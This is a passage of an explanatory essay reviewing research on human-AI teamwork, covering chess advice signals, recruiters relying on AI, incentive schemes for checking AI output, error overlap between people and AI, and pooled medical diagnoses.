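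Ju and Aral explain the result by saying that better text and worse pictures offset each other, but their own estimates support this only weakly. An extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so a gain of 0.32 points would raise clicks by about 1%. An extra point of picture quality was associated with less than 1% more clicks, so the drop in picture quality would lower clicks by only about 0.1%. Nearly all of the gain from better text should therefore have remained, but it was too small to see in the overall comparison. Detecting a 1% difference reliably would have taken roughly fifty times as much data.

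For cost per click, the estimates point in opposite directions. The worse pictures would add about 2 cents, and the better text would save about 2.6 cents. Neither effect is statistically significant, and both are tiny next to the average cost of $7.53. The more likely explanation for the similar performance is that quality differences of this size hardly affect what people do when they see an ad. The link between text quality and clicks is also only a correlation, because Ju and Aral randomly assigned partners, not text quality.

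The experiment doesn't show whether AI made people better at advertising than they would have been alone, because nobody worked alone. Human-AI teams submitted 50% more ads per person than pairs of humans did. The totals imply about 5.8 ads for each human-AI team and about 7.7 for each human pair, so adding a second person to a team produced more ads than adding the AI did. An employer with two workers would still have got more ads, about 11.6, by giving each of them an AI than by pairing them up. We don't know whether the same two people could have made as many by working separately without AI.

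## How advice changes the effort people make

In the ten-step task, an AI that made three steps perfect did not improve the overall result once the person became slightly worse at the other seven. That example assumed that people get worse when they have help. Researchers have tested this assumption with chess players, recruiters and others. Help seems to change how hard people work on their own part, but it is less clear how often this cancels the benefit.

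### Showing a chess player the best move

Poulidis, Ge and colleagues recruited about 300 chess players from 55 countries for *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration* (2025). The players ranged from amateurs to professionals, and 36 held official master titles. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at some critical moments (an action signal). In others, it only alerted them that the moment was critical, and they had to find the move themselves (an attention signal). In the rest, they had no help.

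Action signals improved the move at the critical moment, but on later moves without help, players made more mistakes and took longer to decide. Attention signals improved the critical move less, but players also did better on the moves that followed.

Poulidis and colleagues call the decline after action signals the "uncharted waters" effect, and think it comes from reduced effort. A player who works out a sacrifice alone has already considered the opponent's likely replies, while a player who is given the move has to start thinking about the position after the opponent replies. That would explain why the later moves were slower as well as worse.

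The decline could also occur because an engine's best move may lead to a position that people find hard to play, as it did for the weaker players in Narayanan and colleagues' trial. To separate this explanation from one based on effort, researchers could compare players who received a move with equally strong players who found the same move after an attention signal. Both groups would continue from the same position, but only the second would have worked out the move themselves.

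Both kinds of signal beat no help overall, although the researchers don't report the size of the improvement in game results in their article for managers. A gain at a critical moment can easily be larger than the losses afterwards. In Keren's simulation, one well-timed strong move raised the average score by 15 points. A player who gained that much and then lost 1 point on each of the next five moves would still be 10 points ahead.

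Attention signals may also work partly because players learn from them that a strong move exists, which makes it much easier to look for. Players don't get this information in an ordinary game. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of action signals from attention signals alone. Less experienced players benefited less from attention signals, presumably because they often couldn't find the move even after the warning. Poulidis and colleagues think action signals are better when there is no time to think, such as when a pilot has to avoid a collision.

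### Recruiters with better and worse AI

The chess players could rely on excellent advice, but Fabrizio Dell'Acqua ran an experiment in which the quality of the AI varied. *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024) describes and criticises the experiment. Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 job applications on the applicants' mathematical ability, which had been measured by an international test of adult skills and wasn't obvious from their CVs. Some recruiters had no AI, some had an AI that was right 75% of the time, and others had one that was right 85% of the time.

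Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application and followed its recommendations more blindly. Dell'Acqua called this "falling asleep at the wheel". Ethan Mollick's book *Co-Intelligence* reports that these recruiters made worse decisions than those with the weaker AI or with none.

Collins went back to the working paper and calculated how often the recruiters were right:

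| Help | AI alone | Recruiters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

On this measure, both groups with AI did slightly better than the group without it, so Mollick's summary doesn't hold for accuracy. The 1-point difference between the two AI groups means little, because with roughly 60 recruiters in each group, chance alone could move it by more than 2 points either way.

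Collins is more struck by the gap of 10.6 points between the better AI and the recruiters who used it. Recruiters would have scored 85% by accepting every recommendation. Each decision was a yes or a no, so over 44 applications the gap means that the average recruiter rejected about five more right recommendations than wrong ones. The recruiters apparently read the applications less carefully and still overruled the AI too often. For simple predictions like these, Collins would remove the recruiters.

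Dell'Acqua's main result uses a different measure, which accounts for how confident recruiters were in each decision on a scale from 1 to 5. Recruiters with the weaker AI did better on this measure, but the p-value was just below 0.05, and it reached that level only after Dell'Acqua added more control variables.

Collins also points out that the two groups read different descriptions of their AI. One group read that it had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, and the other that it had performed "well" and made "some". Recruiters may have reacted to this wording rather than to the stated accuracy. If so, an employer could keep people alert just by describing a good AI more modestly. Collins doubts that another experiment would reproduce the difference in decision quality, but he thinks the differences in time and effort are more likely to hold up.

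In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) also found that people made less effort at fact-checking when the AI was confident. Making less effort isn't necessarily a mistake. A recruiter who is right 72% of the time has little to gain from carefully second-guessing an AI that is right 85% of the time.

### What it costs to keep someone looking

Employers often want people to check the AI anyway, because its rare failures can be expensive. Suppose a check takes $1 worth of a worker's time and effort and always finds a failure if there is one. If the worker is rewarded only for catching failures, the reward per failure must be at least $10 when the AI fails 10% of the time, and $100 when it fails 1% of the time, to cover the cost of checking.

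The average cost is still only $1 per check in both cases. But to pay this way, the employer has to be able to tell a caught failure from an answer that was right all along. Many employers see only whether the final answer is right, so they have to reward every right answer, including all those that needed no correction:

| AI's failure rate | Pay needed per right answer | Worker's average gain if they check | Worker's average gain if they don't |
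| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | $10 | $10 − $1 = $9 | 90% of $10 = $9 |
| 1% | $100 | $100 − $1 = $99 | 99% of $100 = $99 |
| 0.1% | $1,000 | $1,000 − $1 = $999 | 99.9% of $1,000 = $999 |

With the AI that fails 10% of the time, 100 answers cost $1,000 and the worker catches about ten failures, at about $100 each. With the AI that fails 1% of the time, 100 answers cost $10,000 and the worker catches about one failure, so each caught failure costs about $10,000.

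Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox in a 2025 paper of that name. In their model, people who can copy a nearly perfect AI have little reason to make any effort, and the pay needed to prevent this grows in proportion to 1/p, where p is the AI's failure rate. According to Knowledge at Wharton, a publication of the business school where both work, a rational manager may delay adopting the AI, or use it without supervision and accept the failures, even if a person and an AI together would produce the best results. The manager may even choose a less reliable AI because people stay more alert with it.

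Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, derive the same result from a more general model. The worker chooses an effort e between 0 and 1. This effort costs them c(e) and gives them a probability q(e) of catching a failure. The final answer is wrong only if the AI fails and the worker misses it, so it is right with probability

1 − p(1 − q(e))

A worker who gets R for each right answer will increase their effort until a little more would cost as much as it earns:

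R × p × q′(e) = c′(e)

Here q′(e) is how much the chance of catching a failure rises with a little more effort, and c′(e) is how much the cost rises. If p halves, R has to double to keep the worker's effort the same.

Employers can spend less on bonuses by paying them only when a whole batch of answers is right. With the AI that fails 1% of the time, a worker who checks nothing has a 37% chance of earning the bonus on a batch of 100 answers, while one who checks everything is certain to earn it at a cost of $100. A bonus of about $158 is enough to make checking worthwhile. This works out to $1.58 per answer, compared with $100 when each answer is rewarded separately. But if the failure rate falls to 0.01%, the batch will probably contain no failures, and the necessary bonus rises to about $10,000.

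Yin and colleagues prove that under any payment rule that depends only on how many of a given set of answers are right, the pay needed to sustain a fixed level of effort grows without limit as the AI approaches perfection, though it may grow more slowly than 1/p. An employer could also keep enlarging the batches as the AI improves, but then a single mistake might cost a worker the pay for thousands of answers.

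The theorem also assumes that pay can't be negative. If the employer could fine a worker $100 for each failure they missed, someone who always checked would never pay a fine, and a wage of $1 per answer would cover their effort. Doctors and auditors who could lose their licence over a missed error already face something like a fine, so the paradox may be less serious for them than for people who label data online and can leave.

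Yin and colleagues propose that employers plant failures. The employer makes the AI give a wrong answer on a small share of tasks, ρ, and pays a bonus b for each one that the worker corrects. For a worker who cares only about average earnings, effort then satisfies

ρ × b × q′(e) = c′(e)

If an employer plants failures in 5% of tasks and pays workers a $20 bonus for each one they catch, checking earns them $1 per task on average, however rarely the AI itself fails. The employer must also pay to prepare the planted tasks, and workers must not be able to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that the AI has made.

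Employers can also lower the cost by using an AI whose failures are predictable, as Knowledge at Wharton recommends. Suppose an AI fails on one case in 100, but always among ten cases that the worker can recognise. The failure rate among those ten is 10%, so the employer needs to pay $10 per right answer, or $100 in total. If the failure could be anywhere, the employer would need to pay $100 per right answer on all 100 cases, or $10,000 in total.

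The workers in these models calculate their own advantage exactly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, make the same assumption and study what happens when the standards an institution applies to results don't match the worker's private costs. Real workers may check out of pride or habit even when checking doesn't benefit them, or fail to check when it does.

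### Paying people to think for themselves

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, tested different payments on real people. They started from Bansal and colleagues' model, in which the effort λ of solving a case alone can make it worthwhile to accept an answer that is less likely to be right than one's own. Holstein and colleagues add a bonus θ for solving a case alone and getting it right. If c is the chance that the AI is right, q the chance that the person is right, γ the reward for a right answer and β the penalty for a wrong one, the person should accept when

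c ≥ q + (θq − λ) / (γ + β)

When θ = λ/q, the last term is zero, so the person should accept only answers at least as likely to be right as their own. For the person in the earlier example who never makes mistakes, a bonus of 0.5 would raise the threshold from 75% to 100%.

In the experiment, 180 people had five minutes to identify objects in up to 30 distorted pictures. For each picture, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or chose from a list of 16 objects themselves. One group earned 6p per right answer. Another earned 3p per right answer, plus a 3p bonus if they had chosen to answer alone. The last group earned 3p per right answer, plus a 6p bonus if they had chosen to answer alone when the AI was unsure.

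| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI was unsure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to answer alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Pictures completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |
| Right answers (accuracy × pictures) | about 16.3 | about 17.0 | about 15.4 |

The bonuses greatly reduced how often people accepted the AI's answer directly, but accuracy hardly changed. Some people collected the bonus by clicking that they would answer alone and then repeating the AI's suggestion, as several admitted afterwards. The 45.4% overstates how common this was, because it also includes people who looked at the picture and agreed with the AI.

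Holstein and colleagues conclude that the targeted bonus improved performance and that the bonus on every picture harmed it. They report both differences in accuracy as highly significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation. With 60 people per group, an ordinary comparison would give a p-value of around 0.6, so the reported significance seems to come from how they weighted the data. The targeted bonus raised accuracy by about 7 points on pictures that people usually identify better than the AI does. That result is more promising, but an ordinary comparison wouldn't find it significant either.

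The ranking of the schemes also depends on whether they are judged by accuracy or by the number of right answers. People with the targeted bonus were the most accurate, but they worked more slowly, reported a heavier mental load, and got the fewest right answers of the three groups in their five minutes.

Paying people can make them try harder, but on some tasks trying harder doesn't improve the result. A person may stare at a badly distorted picture for another ten seconds and still not see what is in it. Incentives for checking should work better for a task like spotting a missing signature on a contract, because almost anyone who looks will notice it.

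### Believing that a teammate is an AI

People may also behave differently just because they think their partner is a machine. Qin, Lee and Sajda (2025), in *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task*, tried to separate the effect of this belief from the effect of the partner's skill. Teams of three steered a spacecraft through rings in virtual reality. One member controlled left and right movement, another up and down, and the third speed. Each could see only part of the surroundings.

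Ten teams had three participants each. In twelve others, two participants flew with "Alice", whom the researchers introduced as a state-of-the-art AI. Alice was really an experimenter who knew the task well and controlled the speed.

The all-human teams passed through significantly more rings (p = 0.0001). The published statistics imply a difference of about 2 standard deviations, several times the average effects in the large reviews. The teams did not differ detectably on the widest rings, but the all-human teams did better on the narrower ones, where the three pilots had to coordinate more closely.

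People who flew with Alice talked less and pressed their controls more often than people in the same roles on all-human teams, though Alice pressed its controls about as often as human speed pilots did. This differs from the slacking that Dell'Acqua described. Qin and colleagues think that people tried to make up for what they saw as the AI's weaknesses, and that this disrupted the team's coordination.

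In the first of three sessions, participants rated Alice as less helpful and a worse leader than human speed pilots. By the third, these differences had become negligible and trust had risen, but the performance gap between teams with Alice and all-human teams remained.

Alice was an expert, so lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Her teammates' belief that she was an AI is a plausible one, but a proper test would have needed a group in which the same expert appeared as a human. Alice also differed from the other pilots in ways unrelated to the AI label. She used a monitor instead of a headset, spoke through a voice changer and had trained to behave consistently from team to team, which may have made her less responsive than an ordinary teammate.

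Qin and colleagues also tested the two kinds of team in separate phases. They excluded 13 of the 23 all-human teams of three, five because someone didn't complete all the sessions and eight because of technical problems, but only one of the 13 teams that flew with Alice. If less committed teams were more likely to drop out, the remaining all-human teams would have been better than average. The difference between the two kinds of team is so large that the label may well explain only part of it.

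### What people learn when help is always available

Effort also affects how well people do later, because they learn by working on problems. Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani studied this in a 12-week training programme for more than 200 chess club members. According to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*, the students played against a chess engine adjusted to their level. At critical positions, they received a tip that there was a best move to find. After moving, they learned whether they had found it and, if not, what it was and why it mattered.

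The researchers also gave some of the students, chosen at random, a button that revealed the best move on demand. Students without the button improved by 64% over the 12 weeks, while those with it improved by only 30%, according to Poulidis's INSEAD Knowledge article *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*. All the students trained with some AI help, so the experiment measures the harm done by the button, not by AI help in general. The group without the button still had AI tips, but these worked like the attention signals in the earlier chess experiment.

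Students who had a button to look up the best move played better in training games than students without it, but worse in tests without AI. Over the 12 weeks, the students without the button improved until they played about as well in training as those with it.

Students with the button learned less partly because they practiced less. They completed 24% fewer training games, and many reported that using the button made training less rewarding. If learning were proportional to the number of games, this drop would have lowered the 64% gain to about 49%. That would explain less than half of the gap, which suggests that they also learned less from each game.

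The students knew they were relying on the button too much, but their requests still rose from about five per game in the first week to 11 in the last. INSEAD Knowledge reports that the button did less harm to students who already spent many hours a week on chess, though even the most motivated learned less with it. Stronger players were not harmed any less than weaker ones.

Asking for help harmed learning when the problem was difficult but within the student's ability. It had little effect when the move was very easy or far too hard to find. A training program could therefore offer the button freely on those problems and withhold it on the ones in between. The evidence for this pattern is weaker than the evidence that the button did harm, because the students chose when to press it.

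## Why overlapping errors limit what a team can gain

Even someone who checks every answer carefully can correct an AI's mistake only if they can find the right answer themselves. A team that chooses between the person's answer and the AI's can therefore be right only when at least one of them is right.

### The ceiling on a team's accuracy

Suppose a person gets 70% of yes-or-no questions right and an AI gets 90% right. If their errors are independent, the AI is no more likely to fail on the questions the person gets wrong than on the others. Multiplying the probabilities gives four cells:

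| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human right | 63% | 7% |
| Human wrong | 27% | 3% |

Both are wrong on 3% of questions, so the team can't score more than 97%.

Errors are rarely independent, because some questions are hard for everyone. Let e_H and e_A be the error rates of the human and the AI. Let ρ be their error correlation, which is 0 for independent errors and rises as the two fail on the same questions more often. Then

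P(both wrong) = e_H × e_A + ρ × √(e_H(1 − e_H) × e_A(1 − e_A))

ceiling = 1 − P(both wrong)

For this person and this AI, the square root is 0.137, which gives:

| Error correlation | Both wrong | Only human right | Only AI right | Ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3% | 7% | 27% | 97% |
| 0.3 | 7.1% | 2.9% | 22.9% | 92.9% |
| 0.51 | 10% | 0% | 20% | 90% |

In the last row, the person is wrong every time the AI is wrong, so they can't improve on the AI's answers. The correlation can't go any higher with these two accuracies.

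The team reaches the ceiling only if it picks the right answer in every disagreement. Overlapping errors lower that ceiling and also make it harder to beat the AI at all. Always following the AI gives 90% accuracy. If errors are independent, the person and the AI disagree on 34 questions in 100, and the AI is right on 27 of them, so the team beats the AI only by choosing correctly in more than 79% of disagreements. If errors have a correlation of 0.3, the team has to choose correctly in more than 89%.

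### Where people and machines make different mistakes

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) measured how much the errors of people and image-recognition programs overlap. The researchers asked 145 people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and to rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five programs sorted the same photographs. The people did not see each other's answers or the programs' answers. The researchers then used a statistical model to combine the answers of two people, two programs, or one of each.

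The underlying confidence scores of a person and a program had a correlation of about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two programs. Because these correlations are between confidence scores, they can't be used directly in the formula for the ceiling. The lower correlation between a person and a program meant that a program could be a more useful partner for a person than a second person, even if the program was less accurate.

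But when Steyvers and colleagues made 320 comparisons with programs of different quality, mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of programs only when the person and the program were about equally accurate. According to their model, mixed pairs could still win with a larger gap in accuracy if people's and programs' scores were uncorrelated, but only up to a limit.

The mixed pairs also did better when the model used both partners' confidence as well as their answers. On the most distorted photographs, this raised their accuracy from 63.6% to 72.2%.

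Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, studied people who did see the AI's answers. They noticed that in earlier experiments the AI had usually been much more accurate than the people. They suspected that those people may have been wrong wherever the AI was wrong, and in many other cases too, as in the last row of the table above. For their own experiment, they picked questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people.

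Teams then did better than both people alone and the AI alone on all three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering questions from a law-school admission test. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI alone scored 84%, and people who saw the AI's answers and confidence scored 89%.

The AI raised people's scores by 20% on the law-school questions but by only 2% on the book reviews. People rarely struggled with the reviews that the AI got right, so it could correct few of their mistakes. Bansal and colleagues also added explanations of the AI's answers. The explanations didn't raise accuracy any further, and they often made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

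### Can overlap make a gain impossible?

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, try to calculate how much overlap rules out synergy. In their model, every question has a yes-or-no answer, and the human and the AI each receive a noisy signal that tends to be higher when the answer is yes. Each party's signal follows one bell curve when the answer is yes and another when it is no, with equal spread, and the party's confidence depends on its signal. The parameter d measures the distance between a party's two curves in standard deviations. A party with a large d tends to be confident when it is right and unsure when it is wrong.

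Guo and colleagues then consider every rule that turns two answers and two confidence levels into one decision. They conclude that some rule beats the better partner if the error correlation is below a threshold, ρ*, and that no rule does otherwise. When both partners have the same accuracy, a, and it is close to 50%, ρ* is roughly a.

A team needs to know how confident its partners are, because confidence can indicate when to depart from the better partner's answer. In the example with independent errors, suppose the person feels certain on 5 of the 7 questions that only they get right, and wrongly certain on 2 of the 27 that only the AI gets right. A team that follows the person only when they feel certain gets 63 + 5 + 25 = 93 questions right, 3 more than the AI alone. Guo and colleagues argue that partners whose errors overlap heavily disagree mostly when both are unsure, so their confidence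 is little help in deciding whom to follow.

The exact threshold is doubtful because, according to a footnote in the paper, the formula is exact only near 50% accuracy. For the person who is 70% accurate and the AI that is 90% accurate, it gives a threshold of 1.43, although no correlation can exceed 1. The paper still applies the simple version to partners who are 75% or 80% accurate.

The claim that a gain is impossible also seems too strong for equally accurate partners. In a bell-curve model, two such partners can always gain something by following whichever of them is more confident, unless their signals are perfectly correlated. Steyvers and colleagues' formula for two similar partners has this property:

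strength of combined signal = strength of one signal × √(2 / (1 + r))

where r is the correlation between the signals. Guo and colleagues give the example of two radiologists who are each 75% accurate and have an error correlation of 0.8, and say that they can't improve by combining their answers. By this formula they would gain about 0.2 percentage points. With an error correlation of 0.4, they would gain about 2 points. Heavy overlap makes the gain too small to be worth a second radiologist's time, which matters more in practice than whether it is exactly zero.

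Guo and colleagues tested their predictions by combining the answers of 4,000 human-AI pairs on Steyvers and colleagues' photographs and 500 pairs on another set of pictures. Predicted and actual team accuracy were closely correlated (0.94 and 0.91). Pairs below the threshold beat their better partner by 4.2 points on average. Pairs above it gained 0.3 points (interval −0.2 to 0.8), which is consistent with no gain or a small one. Gains also increased with the difference between the partners' values of d, from 2.1 points in the third of pairs with the smallest difference to 5.8 in the third with the largest.

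The theorem doesn't cover a conversation in which a person and an AI work out an answer that neither had at first. It also assumes that confidence is reasonably well calibrated, and Guo and colleagues warn that their results don't apply to some chatbots because those chatbots are too confident.

### How close real teams come to the ceiling

Guo and colleagues suggest that most human-AI teams fail because their errors overlap too much. Medical data collected by Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, point to a different explanation. In seven studies, doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then gave a final diagnosis. The published counts are detailed enough to calculate the error correlation and the ceiling for each study:

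| What doctors judged | Doctors alone | AI alone | Error correlation | Ceiling | Team |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knee MRI scans | 76% | 80% | 0.04 | 95% | 77% |
| Heart traces (ECGs) | 59% | 70% | 0.35 | 80% | 66% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 0.01 | 95% | 88% |
| Bleeding risk in the gut | 73% | 83% | 0.16 | 93% | 78% |
| Inflammation in the small bowel | 78% | 81% | 0.37 | 90% | 80% |
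| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 0.13 | 95% | 84% |
| Growths in the large bowel | 77% | 73% | 0.36 | 87% | 80% |

The ceiling was 9 to 16 points above the better partner in every study, yet only three of the seven teams beat both partners. All seven finished between 7 and 17 points below the ceiling. Overlap did reduce what some teams could achieve. With independent errors, the ceiling for the heart traces would have been 88% instead of 80%. But the teams lost more through choosing the wrong answer when doctor and AI disagreed. (The AI was simulated in five of the studies, all except the spinal X-rays and the large bowel, so the researchers partly determined the overlap themselves.)

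Campagner and colleagues suggest that the other four teams fell into a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages doctors from correcting it. Their own counts don't fit this explanation well. In those four studies, doctors kept their original answer in 68% to 87% of their disagreements with the AI, although the AI was right in 56% to 68% of those disagreements. The doctors would have done better if they had accepted the AI's answer more often.

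A person who reconsiders can also exceed the ceiling, since it applies only to choosing between the two original answers. In the X-ray study, the doctor and the AI agreed on a wrong answer in 14 of 288 readings, and the doctor's final answer was right in 10 of those. But in 16 other readings, doctors abandoned a right answer that the AI shared, so these changes lost more right answers than they gained. In the large-bowel study, doctors corrected 245 wrong diagnoses that the AI shared and abandoned 173 right ones.

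### Pooling diagnoses by formula

A team can use a formula to combine its answers instead of relying on people to choose well among them. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) did this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, using 40,762 diagnoses that physicians had made for 2,133 written case descriptions on an online platform. Five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, diagnosed the same cases. Each physician listed one or more possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, and each model listed five.

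The researchers matched every diagnosis to a standard medical vocabulary, so that different names for the same disease counted as one. A diagnosis scored 1 point for first place on a contributor's list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, multiplied by a weight for that contributor's accuracy, and its points were added across lists. They set the weights on one fifth of the cases and tested them on the rest. For example, if three equally weighted contributors each put a different disease first but all put pneumonia second, pneumonia ranks first with 1.5 points, ahead of the other three diseases with 1 point each.

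Groups that combined physicians and models beat individual physicians, individual models, and groups of only physicians or only models. Adding a single physician improved every model, even though four of the five models were better than the average physician. Adding one of the two best models to a group of physicians helped more than adding another physician.

Physicians failed to list the right diagnosis in 49% of cases, and the model with the fewest misses failed to list it in 34%. When this model missed it, a physician still listed it about 30% of the time, so both missed it in roughly 24% of cases. If their errors had been independent, both would have missed it in 17%, so the error correlation was about 0.3. Someone who could always tell which list to trust would have had the right diagnosis in about 76% of cases, 10 points more than the model alone.

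In this study, physicians and models missed the same diagnoses more often than chance would predict, but when both were wrong, they often named different diseases. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, is therefore only partly right to attribute the result to systematically different errors that cancel each other out. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always identical and outvote a right one. Here the vocabulary contained more than 83,000 disorders, so wrong answers were spread across different diseases while right ones added up. Two models were more likely to make the same wrong diagnosis than a physician and a model were.

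Zöller and colleagues expect smaller gains in practice, because the platform's editors may have left out very common and very difficult cases. The models are also old, and physicians may have less to add to current ones.

### Why a formula can succeed where advice fails

The pool's success contrasts with the 2024 trial in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, where a language model hardly helped physicians but did much better alone. Physicians in the trial could ignore the model when it was right. The pool, like Meehl's formulas, weights every source by its past accuracy, and nobody can overrule the result in favor of their own answer.

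*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compares showing people an AI's advice with a simple form of pooling. A person and an AI answer separately, and if they disagree, a second person who hasn't seen the AI's answer breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this with existing answers from ten datasets, on subjects such as skin cancer, fake videos and hotel reviews. Pooling was more accurate in all ten datasets than showing people the AI's advice, by about 4.5 points on average.

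Their averages show what happened when the first person and the AI disagreed. The last column adds the result of simply following the AI:

| Right answers per 100 cases | Person sees advice | Second person breaks tie | Always follow AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only the AI was right at first (21 cases) | 7.1 | 14.9 | 21 |
| Only the person was right at first (13 cases) | 10.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| Total | 17.5 | 21.0 | 21 |

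People who saw the AI's advice adopted only 34% of the correct answers that contradicted their own. The second person had no earlier answer to defend and agreed with the AI in 71% of those cases. But when the AI was wrong, the second person was right only 47% of the time, because cases that are difficult for the AI tend to be difficult for people too. On these averages, asking a second person produced no more correct answers than always following the AI, and it required a second opinion in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure makes most sense where a human has to approve every decision.

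People who judge cases separately can still make the same errors. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), a study of cancer diagnosis, people working without AI were right 67.8% of the time, and majority voting raised this to 70.5%. Three voters with independent errors would have reached 75.6%.

### Freestyle chess

The best-known examples of human-AI synergy come from chess. In 1998, Garry Kasparov introduced "advanced chess", in which each player could consult a chess engine during the game. Freestyle tournaments were later open to humans, engines, and "centaurs", which were teams of a human and an engine. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, report that centaurs consistently finished first in the eight tournaments held between 2005 and 2008, even though engines were already stronger than any human.

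Centaur players said they succeeded partly because they knew when to trust the engine and when to trust themselves. To study this skill separately, Shoresh and Loewenstein simulated a centaur using two programs. Maia, which imitates human players, stood in for a strong amateur. Its partner was a version of Leela that was almost as strong but had learned only by playing against itself. When the two agreed on a move, the team played it. When they disagreed, a third program, the chooser, picked one of the two moves. Each team played 1,000 games against Stockfish, with 1 point for a win and half a point for a draw:

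| Who chose between the moves | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Nobody (Leela alone) | 0.35 |
| Nobody (Maia alone) | 0.40 |
| A strong version of Stockfish | up to 0.50 |
| A program trained on the results of the team's games | 0.54 |
| A near-ideal chooser | 0.80 |

The strong Stockfish would have scored 0.94 playing the games itself, but as a chooser it gained only a quarter of what the near-ideal chooser did. It judged each move as if it, rather than its weaker teammates, would play the rest of the game. The trained program gained 36% of what the near-ideal chooser did. It never saw the two suggested moves and had learned only which player to trust in each kind of position.

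The near-ideal chooser reached 0.80 partly because it played out both moves against an exact copy of the opponent and so knew how the opponent would reply. No real chooser could expect to do as well, so the gap between 0.54 and 0.80 overstates how much a better judge of the two players could gain.

Shoresh and Loewenstein then paired Maia with three increasingly strong versions of Leela, against correspondingly stronger opponents. With the weakest version, Stockfish and the trained program both chose moves well enough for the team to do better than Leela alone, but neither did so with the two stronger versions. The near-ideal chooser still gained a lot with those versions, though it rarely followed Maia. Maia's useful contributions were now a few important moves that were hard to find.

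The four-cell table shows why this happens. Here the person is always right 70% of the time and errors are independent:

| Accuracy of AI | Only human right | Only AI right | Ceiling | Share of disagreements a team must get right to beat the AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 14% | 24% | 94% | more than 63% |
| 90% | 7% | 27% | 97% | more than 79% |
| 99% | 0.7% | 29.7% | 99.7% | more than 97.7% |

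As the AI improves, the person has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to replace a right answer with a wrong one. Ciancarini and Pareschi make the same point about chess, where a person who overrules a much stronger engine is far more likely to make the move worse than to improve it.

The table doesn't capture everything freestyle players contributed, because they did more than choose between two moves. They could run several engines, compare their analyses and decide which positions to examine further. Shoresh and Loewenstein cite a study by Krakowski, Luger and Raisch that compared the same people's results in ordinary and freestyle tournaments. The best players in one were not generally the best in the other, perhaps because freestyle chess depended more on skill in setting up and using the engines.

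## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

When a person and an AI disagree, the team's result depends on whose answer the person chooses. In the earlier example with independent errors, both were right on 63 questions in 100, only the AI on 27, only the person on 7, and neither on 3. Let s be the share of the 27 on which the person adopts the AI's answer, and t the share of the 7 on which they keep their own. If the person never changes an answer that the AI agrees with, then

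team accuracy (%) = 63 + 27s + 7t

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) explains that researchers call s relative AI reliance and t relative self-reliance, and that both ideally equal 1. The team then scores 97%, the highest score it can reach.

The person needs an s above 0.74 to beat the AI's 90%, even if t is 1. They can beat their own 70% with a much lower s, just over 0.10 if t is 0.6.

| What the person does | s | t | Team accuracy |
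| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores the AI | 0 | 1 | 70% |
| Nearly ignores good advice and often gives up right answers | 0.05 | 0.6 | 68.6% |
| Follows the AI in a random half of disagreements | 0.5 | 0.5 | 80% |
| Always follows the AI | 1 | 0 | 90% |
| Usually picks the right answer | 0.9 | 0.9 | 93.6% |

In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues used to test tie-breaking, people who saw advice had an s of about 0.34 and a t of about 0.80. Those values would give the team in this example an accuracy of 78%, which is 8 points above the person alone and 12 points below the AI.

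People do worse with the AI than alone only if they give up right answers almost four times as readily as wrong ones. Misjudging advice therefore easily explains why a team does worse than its AI. But it explains a failure to beat the person alone only if the person nearly ignores the advice, gives up right answers, or loses something else as well. With s = 0.2 and t = 0.8, for instance, accuracy rises from 70% to 74%. If using the AI also makes each question take 6% longer, the person gets no more right answers per hour than they would alone.

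Consider a person who is right 80% of the time and works with an AI that is right 60% of the time. If they keep only 60% of their right answers that the AI contradicts, they will score lower than they would alone, even if they accept all of the AI's correct advice.

### People discount advice

Psychologists studied how people use advice long before AI could give any. In a typical experiment, someone estimates a number, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The weight of advice is

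(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

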